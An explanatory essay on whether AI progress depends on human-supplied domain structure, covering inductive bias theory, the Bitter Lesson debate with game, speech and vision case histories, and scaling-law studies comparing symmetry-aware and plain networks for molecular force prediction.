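# Could AI Progress Be Limited by the Need for Human-Supplied Domain Structure?

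## What is human-supplied domain structure, and how could it limit AI progress?

Domain structure is knowledge about a particular field that narrows what a learning or search system has to consider. For example, a program that predicts a molecule's energy needs fewer examples if its designers build in the fact that rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged. Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge AI still needs from people. Some hold that AI advances quickly only in fields where people have supplied it, so engineering and AI research itself can be automated no faster than people can supply more. Others expect general-purpose learning and search methods, which are not designed for any one field, to pick up the structure from data, or expect AI systems to work it out for themselves.

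Domain structure is one source of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the classic definition in 1980. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts that he defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their agreement with the training examples, and proved that a learner without bias can do no better than memorise those examples. Many biases, such as a preference for short explanations, are not specific to any field.

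### Five ways of supplying structure

People put domain structure into AI systems by five main routes.

- Architecture, the fixed layout of a model's computations. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the convolutional network, a design for images, as the standard case. Its designers start from a network in which everything connects to everything, delete most of the connections and force the rest to share values. The result is (nearly) equivariant: when the image shifts, the output shifts in the matching way.
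- Data and labels. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, cite a model that reached the best results of its time in competition mathematics after further training on 817 curated examples.
- Simulators. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from DeepMind, learned from about 4.9 million games, all of them inside a program that contained the rules of Go.
- Objectives and verifiers. A verifier is a program, simulation, experiment or person that judges whether a proposed solution is good. The mathematical prover AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal problems, and a proof checker could judge each attempt in under a second.
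- The division of a task into steps. To get language models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, Rozanov and colleagues split the job into five checks in a fixed order: the code compiles, it runs, its answers are correct, it beats the standard version for speed, and it is more than twice as fast.

People can often supply the same knowledge in more than one of these ways. A designer who wants a model to account for rotational symmetry can build it into the architecture, or keep a plain architecture and add rotated copies of every training example. So people may still be supplying structure even when the architecture is plain.

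### Why every learner needs some bias

Suppose a learner must find a rule that answers yes or no for every setting of ten on/off switches. The switches have 2^10 = 1,024 settings, and a rule can give either answer for each, so there are 2^1024 possible rules. If the learner is given the correct answers for 100 different settings, it can eliminate every rule that disagrees with them, which leaves 2^924. For any other setting, exactly half of the remaining rules answer yes and half answer no. The learner therefore can't use the examples to predict the answers for the other 924 settings unless it has some reason to favour some of the remaining rules over others. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version by the same kind of counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*.

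Add one piece of structure and the position changes completely. Let the learner assume that the rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "switch 2 is on and switch 7 is off". Each switch must be on, must be off, or does not matter, so only 3^10 = 59,049 candidates exist. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, use a standard bound for problems like this one. If a candidate fits all the examples, its error on new cases is at most

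(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where N is the number of candidates, m is the number of randomly drawn examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 59,049 candidates, 100 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the error is at most 14%.

That is usually enough to predict well, but not always enough to identify the true rule. A hundred random examples will usually identify a rule with four conditions or fewer. A rule with all ten conditions outputs yes for only one setting in 1,024. The examples will probably not include that setting, and many long rules will then fit them equally well. These rules give the same answer for almost every setting, so the predictions remain good.

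The assumption that the rule was a conjunction came from outside the examples, and it could have been wrong. If the true rule were "an odd number of switches is on", the best conjunction would be barely more accurate than a coin flip.

### Is a preference for simplicity enough?

A general form of the counting argument appears in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), which showed that every learning algorithm does equally well on cases outside its training data when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. This holds even for cross-validation, the ordinary practice of keeping whichever method did best on held-out data. Over all possible problems, keeping the worst method instead would give the better result just as often. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, and people often cite them as proof that each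 field needs its own specially designed learner.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reject that use of the no free lunch theorems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all possible datasets are close to random noise by this measure, and no learner could learn anything from them. Real datasets compress well. A learner that leans towards simple explanations could therefore succeed in many fields without specific knowledge of any of them.

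A leaning can do the same work as a restriction. In the bound that Wilson uses, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of examples and P(h) is the weight that a rule h receives before any data arrive. No rule has to be excluded in advance. If simple rules get large weights, a simple rule that fits needs few examples to earn trust, and a complicated one needs many. Wilson calls this a soft bias. He cites work in which a soft preference for rotation symmetry did as well on molecules as a network with the symmetry built in, and needed very little data to get there. People still had to name rotation as the thing to prefer, however, so the result is better evidence that structure can be flexible than that a learner can go without it.

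Two studies give more direct evidence for a broad bias. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, arranged the columns as if they were pixels, and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks did well, although the tables had no spatial structure for an image model to use. Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias. They weakened one network's preference for simple functions by widening the spread of its initial random parameters, then trained networks on half of the 128 settings of seven binary inputs and tested them on the other half. When the target function was simple, the network with the strong preference made far fewer errors than the weakened one. A learner that picked at random among the functions fitting the data did no better than chance. When the target was very complex, all of them did badly.

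So a general preference for simplicity helps a learner a great deal, provided that the truth is simple in the relevant sense. Ebtekar and colleagues show why that condition matters with an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round after 18. A function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it returns its input, and so sends 0 to 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the same three points and sends 0 to 9. We can't justify the first function by saying that it belongs to a small family of candidates, because the second belongs to an equally small one. The first is simpler only relative to the language in which we write functions down, and any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises the same difficulty for neural networks, where a model that is simple under one way of writing its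 parameters need not be simple under another.

Experience cannot supply the first preference either. A learner might study many past problems and infer which kinds of rule tend to be true, but that inference is itself a learning problem, so the same counting applies to it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, accepts that we need not believe all problems are equally likely. He argues that the fact that some problems are more likely than others does not by itself identify which algorithm suits the real world, and that a preference for short programs is one more assumption about the world.

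It may well be a good assumption. The theorems show that a learner needs some bias, but not that people must supply a new one for each field, such as chemistry or chip design. A designer can build a broad bias into a learner once and use it everywhere. The simplicity reply, however, does not show that field knowledge has no value. A law may take one line in a physicist's notation but many in a general-purpose language, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that specialised methods with background information can beat a universal learner by a wide margin. How large that margin is in a given field, and how much data closes it, are empirical questions.

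### The argument for a human limit

Put as explicitly as possible, the case for a limit runs as follows.

1. Progress in a field needs structure that narrows the search.
2. Learning from obtainable data does not provide enough of it.
3. AI systems cannot create the rest themselves.
4. People supply it slowly, and they must supply it afresh for each problem.

Therefore progress in the field keeps to a human pace, and people remain central to it.

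"Engineering" here covers both building AI systems and designing physical things such as aircraft parts, chips and chemical processes. The premises might hold for only one of these, since a computer can test a new program in minutes while a chemical synthesis may take weeks.

Human-supplied domain structure has to mean knowledge of the field. If it meant any bias at all, the claim that AI needs it would be easy to grant but would not support the rest of the argument. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, supports the stronger reading. His review of 186 papers found that researchers in separate fields first tried language models on their data and then put specialised parts back. Protein researchers, for example, added symbols for three-dimensional shape after the plain sequence of amino acids proved insufficient. His conclusion covers models that work through language, though, and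 he notes that another model, TabPFN, competes with specialised systems mainly because it has trained on a huge range of synthetic tasks.

Whether data can make up for missing human-supplied structure depends heavily on what data can be obtained. Several of AI's best-known successes used millions of attempts, each scored almost instantly. Rozanov and colleagues argue that methods relying purely on data will hit a limit where each score takes hours or weeks.

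Ebtekar and colleagues prove that no short program can generate information about unseen data out of nothing. They apply the same limit to human engineers, who can pass on the information they have but cannot create more, so the theorem does not show that AI systems are any less able than people to create structure. Any advantage people have must therefore lie in what they know and have not written down, in their access to laboratories and instruments, or in finding good ideas with less computation. The theorem does not address the last of these because it ignores computing time, which is limited in practice.

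Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that many standard learning algorithms must be given a model, and with it a bias, for each application. Rozanov and colleagues likewise rely on a human expert to choose the stages, write the checks and set the thresholds, but their experiment used the same five checks for all 100 programming problems. In practice, people may need to supply structure only once for each type of problem, which matters more if they are slow to supply it.

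The conclusion also contains two claims that can come apart. If people could supply structure quickly, they might remain indispensable without holding anything up.

### The opposing view

The opposing view is that a flexible learner with a broad preference for simplicity will find most of a field's structure in data. Where data run short, AI systems will take over the work of writing simulators and tests and dividing up tasks, which people now do. Others can copy for free whatever people still contribute, so people rarely have to contribute the same thing twice. Progress would then depend on computing power, data and experiments, and human involvement would shrink as the systems improve. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known statement of this confidence in general methods.

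Goldblum and colleagues add that a machine can even choose the learner. They calculate that if it tries 100 million designs and keeps the one that scores best on 20,000 held-out examples, there is a more than 99% probability that the score will be within 3.4 percentage points of that design's true accuracy. Someone or something still has to propose the designs and label the examples, but choosing among the designs no longer requires a practitioner's judgement.

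Some of the evidence for this side comes from Rozanov and colleagues, who favour human structure. Their stage-by-stage prompts raised the share of correct GPU kernels from 2% to 12% for a general language model, but only from 22% to 23% for a sibling model with extra training on code. The extra training had already provided most of the benefit of the expert's prompts, although both models still depended on human-written tests.

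## How often have general methods overtaken built-in knowledge?

Confidence in general methods rests mostly on history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton attributes this pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers usually work as if the amount of computation they have were fixed. If it were, adding their own knowledge of the field would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it gain the advantage. Sutton names search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning as two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of computation.

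He then describes a pattern that he finds in one field after another:

1. Researchers build their knowledge into a system.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. The gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up search and learning.

He thinks built-in knowledge gets in the way because it takes up researchers' time, they become attached to it, and it makes methods more complicated and so harder to scale. He accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle.

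This is a generalisation about the past, and people often read more into it than it claims. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps at first, so an example of it helping today does not count against him. He also gives no dates for new fields, which makes the claim hard to refute, because wherever human knowledge is still ahead, a supporter can say that the fourth step has yet to come. He does not say that one system must do everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts his lesson but distinguishes knowledge of a field from specialisation in it. A system can train on a single task and still receive very little human knowledge about it.

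### Chess

Sutton's first case is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He credits massive search, and Deep Blue did examine about 200 million positions a second. But it evaluated them using about 8,000 features, most of them tuned by hand. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), list a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for its success. Deep Blue won through both search and human knowledge, and the best chess programs kept using handcrafted evaluation for another twenty years.

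AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a much cleaner case. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compared it with Stockfish, a champion chess engine. At the time, Stockfish scored positions by features people had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety. It also had an opening book, tables of solved endgames and many hand-written rules about which moves to skip. AlphaZero had none of this and began by playing at random. In each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated the result, and a search used the network to look ahead. Training then pushed the network's suggestions towards the moves the search had rated best, and its estimates towards the actual results. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. AlphaZero trained for nine hours,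 playing 44 million games against itself on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72.

People still supplied the complete rules, which the search used to look ahead. They also matched the network to the board's grid, encoded how each piece moves, and set a few numbers, such as the maximum length of a game.

Stockfish's developers then adopted learning too. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, they trained the network in version 14 on billions of positions from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. In version 16.1 they removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether. Human ideas have since returned on a smaller scale. Version 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. Version 19 dropped some of those inputs as redundant and gained strength from new ones that describe pairs of pawns. Stockfish,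 which dominates computer chess in 2026, therefore learns its evaluation from data, but people still help choose the network's inputs.

### Go

Go gives the most detailed record because its programs lost their human-supplied structure in stages. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the first AlphaGo on 30 million positions from human games, with handmade features as extra inputs. They then had it play 30 million games against itself to learn how to judge a position. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, a result that experts had thought was at least a decade away.

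AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games or handmade features. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that after 36 hours of training the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0.

They also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It was better than AlphaGo Zero at first but fell behind within a day, which fits Sutton's pattern. But this network only imitated people, while AlphaGo Zero kept improving through play, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of human knowledge. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same learning algorithm and kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the handmade features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days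 on 29 million games, beat it by 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Zero was still given the rules, a scoring system and the board's grid structure. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, which gave eight training examples for every position. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, although AlphaZero had played more than four times as many games in training.

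AlphaZero's search used the rules of each game to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues removed the rules from the search in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). Their program, MuZero, instead used a network that learned to predict only what planning requires: good moves, the likely winner and any points scored. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. For each of these three games, they used 1,000 chips to play and 16 to train the network.

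MuZero still relied partly on built-in rules. The software that ran each game enforced them, gave MuZero the legal moves in the current position, and determined the winner. MuZero could learn how the game worked because it practised on software that already followed the rules.

MuZero also set records on a collection of 57 Atari video games. A version designed to need less data used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. In Go, MuZero's learned model was as useful as the true rules, even in searches much longer than those it had trained with. Longer searches helped only slightly in the Atari games, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate there.

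### Speech and vision

In the 1970s DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of unseen states, with probabilities estimated from recordings. The statistical methods won. Rogers (2026) quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek as saying that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

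The winning approach still relied on a good deal of linguistics. Nottingham writes in *the bitter lesson six years on* that engineers first converted the sound into handmade features, and that each state in the model represented part of a phoneme. In 2020, a system called wav2vec 2.0 used neither. It learned its own features from about 53,000 hours of raw, untranscribed recordings, and some of what it learned corresponds to human phonemes. People still supplied a convolutional first stage and a smaller set of transcribed speech.

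In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed local features. Convolutional networks replaced these, and Sutton counts that as another success for general methods, although he notes that the networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". This seems to conflict with his advice elsewhere in the essay not to build in symmetries.

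The Vision Transformer removed convolution the following year. It cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so it does not assume that neighbouring pixels matter most. Nottingham reports that it achieved the best results after training on more than 300 million images. When it trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million images, it did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks, so it needed the extra data to make up for the missing assumption. People still chose how to divide the images into patches and provided labelled images.

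### Did the human work disappear or move?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that AI's successes had all needed a great deal of human ingenuity and that general methods only move that ingenuity elsewhere. People designed convolution to handle shifted images, they put knowledge into the labels on training images, and they have to design a suitable network and training procedure for most problems. Brooks wants researchers to count everything a method requires, including computing power and energy.

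His main example, convolution, remained necessary for the best vision systems for less than two years. His point about labels has held up better, since both wav2vec 2.0 and the Vision Transformer still needed them. The Go programs also support his point about design. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 points, and that merging its two networks into one added roughly 600 more. These gains from human design were very large, since a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four.

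However, neither improvement contained any knowledge of Go. The newer type of network came from image recognition. AlphaZero used the same network design and almost the same settings for three board games, and MuZero used much of that design for Atari games. Brooks therefore shows that people were still necessary, but not that progress in each new field was limited to the pace of human work.

### Are the cases typical?

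Sutton chose his examples after the winners were known. Nottingham, who supports the lesson, says it becomes visible only in hindsight. A fair count would list attempts to build in knowledge, including those that lasted, and calculate the share that general methods later overtook. The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* cites a review that comes close to this for computer vision. The review covered twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading conference in the field, and found strong adherence to Sutton's principles. There seems to be no such count for AI as a whole. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) complained that nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many problems.

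The fields may also be unusual. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) objects that games, speech recognition and object classification are closed-ended, whereas common sense is open-ended. Language models have weakened this objection because they now handle much everyday reasoning. However, Rogers quotes Sutton himself as saying that these models are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge.

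A more serious difficulty is that Sutton writes about computation and says little about data. In Go the two are nearly interchangeable, since a computer that has the rules can play and score as many games as its computing budget allows. In many other fields, computation is a poor substitute for data. AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021) gives the example of predicting whether a heart-lung transplant will succeed. Surgeons have performed only a few hundred of these operations worldwide, and more computing power won't increase the number of cases to learn from.

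*Epistemic Compression* (2026) extends the objection to fields that change over time. It argues that Sutton assumes unlimited data from a stable world, and that simple methods with built-in knowledge do better when data are limited and conditions shift. In one example, a doctor refuses to let a model use a patient's time of admission as a predictor, on causal grounds that "no amount of data can learn". That claim is too strong, because records from hospitals with different routines could show that the pattern does not carry over. But someone would have to collect those records, and until then the doctor's knowledge is useful.

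The pattern still turns up in new places. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes language models that learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples. The version with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to set out its answers properly and check them, while the trillion-parameter version did both without it. Human guidance became unnecessary within a single project, although this guidance concerned general habits of reasoning rather than knowledge of a particular field.

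### When does built-in structure last?

In *The Bittersweet Lesson* (2025), on the blog Theory and Practice, the physicist Kyle Cranmer takes a position between Sutton and his critics. He says we do not know when built-in structure helps in the long run. Physics is a good field for examining this question because some of its symmetries are exact. In his notes on Sutton's essay, the writer Michael Nielsen mentions physics problems, raised by Cranmer and the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende, that needed built-in symmetries.

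In games, exact truths have outlasted human opinions only some of the time. Programs stopped using human opinions about good chess before they stopped using built-in rules. But AlphaZero also worked without an exact symmetry of Go, with no visible loss, while Stockfish recently improved with pawn-pair inputs, which only reflect someone's idea of what might be useful. Researchers have no reliable way to tell in advance which knowledge will keep helping. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports that choosing an architecture for a given dataset is still largely trial and error, and that testing is the only precise way to compare the biases of two architectures. Researchers can at least use scaling laws, which measure how error falls as models and datasets grow, to check whether an advantage is shrinking.

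### What the record supports as a forecast

In all four fields, learned systems matched or overtook systems that relied on much more human knowledge. This is good evidence against assuming that whatever people supply today will always be necessary, but much weaker evidence about when it will stop being necessary. In Go, programs stopped needing human games two years after AlphaGo's first professional victory. In chess, handcrafted evaluation remained the strongest approach for twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. Convolution lasted about thirty years in vision, and speech recognition took more than forty to get from the DARPA competition to wav2vec 2.0. These figures depend on the starting point chosen, since Sutton says that Go as a whole ran twenty years behind chess.

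Experts have predicted the timing badly. AlphaGo arrived about a decade earlier than they expected. In 2021 the AI100 panel wrote that the dominance of deep learning might be coming to an end, and cited convolutional networks for vision as an example of the right architecture for the job. The Vision Transformer had appeared the year before, and deep learning is still dominant in 2026. Sutton's estimate of "slightly longer" than a typical research project does not fit speech or vision either.

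This record makes it reasonable to expect that learned components will replace some of the structure that chemical engineers, for example, now build in by hand. It doesn't show whether that would take two years or forty. It might not even apply to chemical engineering, because every field in it had either a simulator that could produce unlimited practice or a huge supply of existing recordings and pictures.

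## Does built-in structure stop mattering as models grow?

If Sutton's pattern holds in general, built-in structure should help small models and matter less as models and datasets grow. Predicting the forces between atoms is a good test because the main symmetry is exact and researchers now have millions of training examples. Several groups have run versions of this test since 2024, and their results differ.

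### Rotational symmetry in molecules

To simulate a molecule, chemists calculate the force on each atom, move the atoms a tiny distance and repeat, often millions of times. Accurate forces usually come from density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, but the calculation typically takes eight times as long when the number of atoms doubles. Researchers therefore train neural networks called machine-learned interatomic potentials, which take in the type and position of every atom and predict the molecule's energy and the force on each atom. The training labels come from density functional theory, so they depend on human-made theory whatever the network's design.

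Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, but each force is an arrow and has to turn with the molecule. If R is the rotation, x the positions of the atoms and f the network's force predictions, the requirement is

f(Rx) = R f(x).

The simplest way to build in rotational symmetry is to give the network only distances and angles, which rotation does not affect. More elaborate designs let the network store arrows, or more complicated directional patterns called high-order features, and allow only operations that keep these turning with the molecule. The alternative, called data augmentation, is to train an unrestricted network on rotated copies of the molecules. The network then learns the symmetry only approximately, and uses some of its training to learn a fact people already knew. Building the symmetry in avoids this, but the special operations tend to run slowly on graphics chips.

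### What a scaling law can show

For many kinds of network, error falls with the computation used in training according to a simple scaling law:

L = F × C^(−γ),

where L is the error on new examples, C is the amount of computation, F sets the overall level and γ is the scaling exponent. If γ is 0.25, for instance, it takes 16 times as much computation to halve the error.

Now compare an unstructured network (u) with a structured one (s). The ratio of their errors is

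L_u / L_s = (F_u / F_s) × C^(γ_s − γ_u).

If the two exponents are equal, the structured network keeps the same proportional advantage at every budget. If the structured network has the larger exponent, its advantage grows without limit. Sutton's pattern occurs only if the structured network has the smaller exponent, in which case the unstructured network eventually overtakes it, at C = (F_u / F_s)^(1/(γ_u − γ_s)).

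The exponent itself combines two effects. A common formula splits the error into a part that shrinks with the number of parameters N and a part that shrinks with the amount of data D:

L = A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β).

Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so if N grows as C^a, D can grow only as C^(1−a). The best split makes both parts shrink at the same rate, which requires αa = β(1 − a). Solving for a gives γ = αβ/(α + β). Built-in structure can therefore make a network gain more from extra data but less from extra parameters, leaving γ almost unchanged.

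### A constant advantage with colliding objects

Roughly the same thing happened in an earlier experiment outside chemistry. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) simulated scenes of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding. They trained two transformers, one standard and one equivariant with a similar layout, to predict where the objects would be a moment later. Training budgets ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations.

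The exponent was 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The equivariant transformer had about half the error at every budget tested. With exponents near 0.25, the standard transformer would need roughly 16 times the computation to match it. If extrapolated, the two fitted lines cross at around 10^27 operations, about a hundred times the figure Brehmer and colleagues give for the largest language models of the time, but the intervals are too wide to say whether the lines would meet there, or at all.

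The experiment also separates the effects of limited data from those of limited computation. With computation fixed and little distinct data, the standard transformer performed far worse than the equivariant one. Adding rotated copies of the data closed the gap if the standard transformer went through the data thousands of times. When data were plentiful and it saw each example only once, the copies made no difference and the equivariant transformer stayed ahead.

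Two features of the study make it hard to tell how much the advantage would matter in practice. Counting operations makes the equivariant design look better than it would if training time were measured, since two networks with the same count could differ by up to ten times in training time. The "unstructured" transformer also had plenty of built-in structure, because its designers forced each object to move rigidly and restricted half of its attention heads, the parts that exchange information between surfaces, to surfaces of the same object.

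### A growing advantage with atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much larger effect. They trained on 34 million molecules, using each one once. They compared four message-passing architectures, which repeatedly update the network's internal description of each atom using the descriptions of its neighbours.

| Architecture | Geometry built in | Data exponent β | Size exponent α | Compute exponent γ |
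|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | No rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | High-order directional patterns | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 |

Here the structured networks gained more from both extra data and extra parameters. Their advantage also grew when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training in hours on identical chips, which answers the common objection that equivariant networks are efficient only in theory.

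It is less clear that symmetry is the cause. GemNet-OC stores no arrows, yet its exponent is well above EGNN's, perhaps because each of its messages can involve four atoms at once. Raising the order of the directional patterns inside eSEN from two to four also improved the exponent. Every version of eSEN obeys the symmetry, so that gain must come from a richer description of geometry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh find the size of the effect puzzling. The positions of n atoms take about 3n numbers to describe, and a rotation takes only three, so removing rotations should not simplify the problem much.

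They also tried to teach the plain network the symmetry through training. In one test, they added a penalty for wrong predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule. Training then took about six times as much compute, and the compute exponent did not change. In another, they trained on only 1% of the data and went through it 100 times. The network eventually overfitted without rotated copies, but with them it returned to its earlier exponent of about 0.14. Rotated copies substituted for fresh data, as they had with the colliding objects, but they did not reproduce whatever makes eSEN's curve so steep.

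### How much computation would replace the structure?

The fitted values allow a direct calculation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measure C in units of 10^15 operations, and their fits give F = 0.928 for the plain network and 0.703 for eSEN. At C = 1,000, eSEN's error is

0.703 × 1,000^(−0.403) ≈ 0.0434.

The plain network's error at the same budget would be about 0.35, eight times as high. To reach 0.0434 it would need

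C = (0.928 / 0.0434)^(1/0.142) ≈ 2.3 × 10^9,

which is some two million times more computation. In absolute terms it is 2.3 × 10^24 operations, around a quarter of the budget of a very large language model in 2024, and all of it would go on matching a result that eSEN reaches for 10^18.

That figure is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the fitted range. The largest networks in the study were those that fit in the memory of a single 40-gigabyte chip. The figure is also sensitive to the exponent. A second way of fitting the same experiments gives the plain network an exponent between 0.142 and 0.159, and using the upper value cuts the figure tenfold. At C = 10, the same formula gives a multiple of about 490 instead of two million. The experiments support the claim that the gap widened over the budgets tested, but they provide little evidence about how wide it gets beyond those budgets.

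They also leave out the most important competitor, the plain transformer. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh wanted to include transformers but found them unstable when scaled up, so their unstructured network is a simple message-passing design that few people would choose for a very large model.

### A transformer with no built-in physics

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, did get a plain transformer to work. They used the architecture of Llama 2, a language model, with atom types and raw coordinates as input. It had no built-in rotational symmetry or list of neighbouring atoms. They trained it first to predict rounded values one after another, much as a language model predicts words, and then to predict exact energies and forces. In both stages they rotated the molecules at random.

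The largest transformer, with one billion parameters, was trained on the same 4 million molecules as a small eSEN with six million parameters, using a similar amount of computation (about 10^20 operations). The transformer's error was 9% lower for energies (118 against 130 millielectronvolts) and 41% higher for forces (18.4 against 13.0 millielectronvolts per ångström). It ran faster despite its size, because chip makers and programmers have spent years optimising transformers.

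Some of what the model learned resembles known physics. When a molecule was rotated, the predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly. In the early layers, attention between atoms fell off roughly as 1/r², where r is their distance apart, like an electrostatic force. In later layers it fell off roughly as 1/r, like an electrostatic energy. Most of the drop in the early layers came between 6 and 12 ångströms, about where designers of message-passing networks set their cut-off by hand. Some attention heads learned patterns that a designer would be unlikely to specify, such as attending more to distant atoms than to near ones.

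These resemblances are only suggestive, because an attention score is not a force. Kreiman and colleagues ran a better test with invented energies that followed a known rule: 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴. With little data and a small network, the exponent in the attention scores changed with the true one but was well off in value. It moved closer as they increased the data and network size, but stayed slightly too low. Supporters of general methods predict this behaviour, though this setting was very simple.

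### Can both results be right?

Extrapolating the fits of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh to the budget that Kreiman and colleagues used predicts that the plain network's error would be about 25 times eSEN's. The transformer's actual error was much closer to eSEN's. Either the fits fail at that scale, or the curve for plain message passing does not apply to transformers, or the small eSEN was a poor use of such a large budget.

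The studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

- Architecture. Message passing spreads information only from neighbour to neighbour, and the plain version got worse when its designers added layers. In a transformer every atom can attend to every other from the first layer.
- Training. The transformer had a pre-training stage and then 60 passes through the data. The main experiments of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a single pass, with no pre-training.
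- Data. One set held 34 million neutral molecules. The other held 4 million, with metal complexes and charged molecules among them.
- Measure. The scaling fits combine energy and force errors in one number. Reported separately, they favour different models.

The largest difference is that an exponent describes how a network improves over many budgets, while Kreiman and colleagues compare the two designs at one budget. Two designs that improve at different rates can still perform similarly at a single budget. Kreiman and colleagues fit scaling laws for the transformer, and correctly predicted the performance of a larger version from three smaller ones, but they fit none for eSEN. Their result shows that a network without built-in symmetry need not be hopeless at this task, but it leaves open whether the structured design improves faster as the budget grows. Finding out would require training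 both designs on the same data at several budgets, with the best model size for each design at each budget.

### Learning the symmetry through an extra training goal

TransIP, a method described in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials Without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025), takes a middle course between building rotational symmetry into a model and hoping the model learns it from rotated copies of the data. A transformer turns a molecule into an internal description, a long list of numbers, and does the same for a rotated copy of the molecule. A small second network takes the first description and the rotation, and predicts the second description. Training penalises the difference between the predicted and actual descriptions, so rotations come to have a predictable effect inside the transformer.

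With 1 million training molecules, the transformer trained with the extra goal had a force error of 255 millielectronvolts per ångström, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained on rotated copies alone. The gap was wider for larger networks. After five passes through 4 million molecules, a 302-million-parameter version had an error of 58 with the extra goal and 485 without it.

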